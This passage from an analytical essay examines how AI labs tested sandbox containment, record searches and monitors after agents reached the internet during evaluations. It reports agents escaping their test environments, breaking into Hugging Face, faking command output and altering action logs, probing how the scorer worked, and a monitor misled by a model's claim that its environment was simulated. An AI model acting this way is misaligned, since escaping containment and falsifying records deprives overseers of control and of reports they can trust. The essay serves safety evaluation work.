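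These calculations treat the runs as independent, but they weren't. Four of the six came from the same exercise and attacked the same company. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 were working on different challenges, but Anthropic found that they used the same route out.

Runs that share a configuration also share its faults, and clean runs are poor evidence that the configuration is sound. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody has left internet access open, and that when it is open, an agent does something noticeable with it in one run out of 10,000. The alternative to relying on clean runs is a connection check that would detect an open route 99% of the time and never raise a false alarm.

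| Evidence | Chance that the internet is open |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 1,000 clean runs | 4.5% |
| One connection check that finds nothing | 0.05% |

The thousand runs hardly change the answer because they would probably have been clean whether or not the connection was open. These figures are invented, but the check would be far more informative than the runs under almost any assumptions in which agents rarely use an open connection.

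Each check covers only one configuration, though. If a company sets up 20 environments in the same way and all 20 pass, up to 14% of environments set up that way could still be faulty, by the same 95% standard. The company should therefore check the twenty-first instead of relying on the first 20 results. People should still read transcripts, which can reveal a route that nobody thought to check.

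### What Anthropic's searches missed

Anthropic's searches through its own records were a test of sensing, because they showed how well the company could find an incident that had already happened. The first search missed the fourth incident. It covered only runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, so a mistaken belief about access could keep a transcript out of the search. Anthropic also relied on an AI agent for the search because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Anthropic came across the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR.

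The second search, of about 481 million transcripts, didn't depend on that belief. A simple scan covered all of them, and Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million, about 2%, that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Finding all four is reassuring, but a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. It could learn more by hiding 60 transcripts with varied planted faults among the real ones. If the search found them all, Anthropic could be 95% confident that the search catches more than about 95% of faults, at least those like the planted ones.

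A transcript can also be wrong. OpenAI's agents faked some of the command output in their transcripts. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that the agents had also altered some action logs, though not the ones used for the transcripts. A network record kept on a machine the agent can't reach would be a useful second source.

### A monitor that believed the model

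Anthropic also replayed its first three incidents through several monitors to see which would have caught them. One was an offline monitor that uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read transcripts after the fact and a second stage to filter what it flags. This monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the prompts, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

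Reading a model's reasoning can still help a monitor. The research model's actions alone didn't trigger the same monitor, which would have caught the model when shown its reasoning, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm it was causing and written it down. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and follow up an alarm from either, though it would have to pay for the second pass. OpenAI has estimated that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026).

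The table gives the share of actions or turns that each monitor flagged or would have blocked. "Auto mode" is a feature of Anthropic's coding product in which a classifier checks each proposed action before it runs.

| | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, with reasoning | About 1% | About 50% | Would have caught it, no rate given |
| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
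| Classifiers for dangerous hacking | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |

Although the hacking classifiers look the most consistent, Anthropic doesn't use them in these tests because they also react to the opening instructions, which tell the model to break into something. They would therefore stop every legitimate run of the test as well, and a catch rate means little without the rate of false alarms.

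Someone who writes in a safety case that "monitoring is in place" might mean only that a monitor exists. For the claim to carry any weight, the author has to say what share of the activity the monitor covers, what share of planted faults it catches and how often people act on an alarm in time. If these are 90%, 80% and 70%, the chance of stopping an attack is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 50%.

Each of the three assumptions has failed in practice or in replay. OpenAI had monitors that read its agents' reasoning, but it didn't run them on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's offline monitor had broad coverage but would have missed Mythos 5. When a different tool at OpenAI raised an alarm in June, staff let the run continue.

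OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but during its investigation the company used hindsight to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. If the current monitors share that tuning, replaying the same incident is an easy test. A harder test would use planted faults that the monitor's designers haven't seen, some with a plausible excuse attached. Even a monitor that caught 20 out of 20 planted faults could have a true catch rate as low as 86%.

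### When to test again

OpenAI repaired the package service and resumed testing, and a day later its agents were online again. After a repair, testers should therefore search for new ways out as well as check that the old flaw is gone.

A company can decide in advance which other changes invalidate a test result. Obvious candidates are a new tool or account, a change to a shared service, a new testing partner, an edit to the monitor's instructions, and a more capable model. A more capable model made AISI's decision to leave internet access open out of date.

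Anthropic had already applied a rule of this kind to its training environments. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10% as faulty, and required every repaired one to pass a new review before anyone could train on it. But reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and those flawed environments stayed in use.

A safety case is supposed to stay current from early development until the system is retired, and engineers who work on self-driving cars have a practical way to do this. They attach a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a limit, to a claim in the case. If the claim is that the cars give pedestrians enough room, the indicator might be how often per million miles a car passes them closer than a set distance. When the fleet exceeds the limit, the claim is in doubt and the company has to re-examine it, even if nobody was hurt.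 Some engineers also feed data from the running system into the safety case to show which claims have lost their support.

An AI company could do the same with unexpected internet connections and set the limit at zero. OpenAI's agents would have exceeded it by 26 May, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. An indicator like this covers the network and the model together, which suits the whole-system approach to safety cases that *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends.

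The comparison with cars is limited because pedestrians don't study the indicator, whereas OpenAI's agents read the paper that described their test and ran experiments to find out how the scorer worked. An agent that knew which connections people count might look for one they don't. The company would have to keep the measurement out of the agent's reach and vary the checks behind it.

### Asking outsiders to repeat the work

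People who test an assumption about a system they built may mistakenly believe it themselves. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the internet connection was open, and each may have thought the other had dealt with internet access.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of testing OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company. Rein and Kaufman could read its code, its internal documents and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They mainly wanted to estimate what share of agent activity OpenAI monitored and to find out whether an agent could disable or subvert the monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities. But they assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, without the changes OpenAI was then making, so someone would have to repeat the exercise to learn whether those changes worked.

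METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to examine the agents' behaviour and reasoning, but not the effectiveness of the safeguards or of the planned repairs. Their investigation is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's containment now holds.

What outsiders can test also depends on their access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, although Anthropic did not redact their review. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has since begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. An evaluator with that access might be able to run the connection check, while an outsider with only a report has to rely on what the company reports.

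### What the testers changed

Anthropic acknowledged that it had depended mostly on one safeguard, which was setting up the test environment correctly. It moved its riskier tests into stronger isolation and added a live monitor that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now confirm that each exercise can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for a solution elsewhere.

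Anthropic wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," instead of facts, such as "You do not have internet access." If somebody misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but the factual statement becomes false and the model may draw the wrong conclusion from what it sees.

OpenAI put separate network controls around each sandbox and around the larger cluster of machines, so that one failure shouldn't be enough to let a model out. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates them with tools. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls still work.

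AISI used to grant internet access by default in this kind of test, but staff must now justify it each time. AISI is also building finer network controls and real-time monitoring of tests.

### The cost in realism

A more tightly sealed test can also be less informative. AISI had given its models internet access to measure what they could do with the online tools and information a human attacker would have. Without these, a model may fail a task it could do in real use, and its developer might then release it with too few safeguards. An obviously sealed environment gives the model another clue that it is being tested.

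Testers can recover some of the realism by putting tools and saved copies of websites inside the environment. OpenAI now restricts its high-risk work to a cached service of this sort. In May, some of its agents used an earlier web cache to send requests to Hugging Face and create a repository there. A store of saved pages can't pass on such requests, but a service that fetches live pages might, so testers have to trace that service like any other shared service.

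Some tests may still need the live internet. Anthropic says it will work with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope. The safety of these tests depends almost entirely on the monitor, so they should measure how often it catches such runs before they open the connection.

For most tests of hacking ability, the loss of realism seems worth accepting if the developer reports that the model was tested offline. If a model solves 40% of the tasks offline, that is roughly the least it can do with a connection, so the developer should choose safeguards for a model that can do more.
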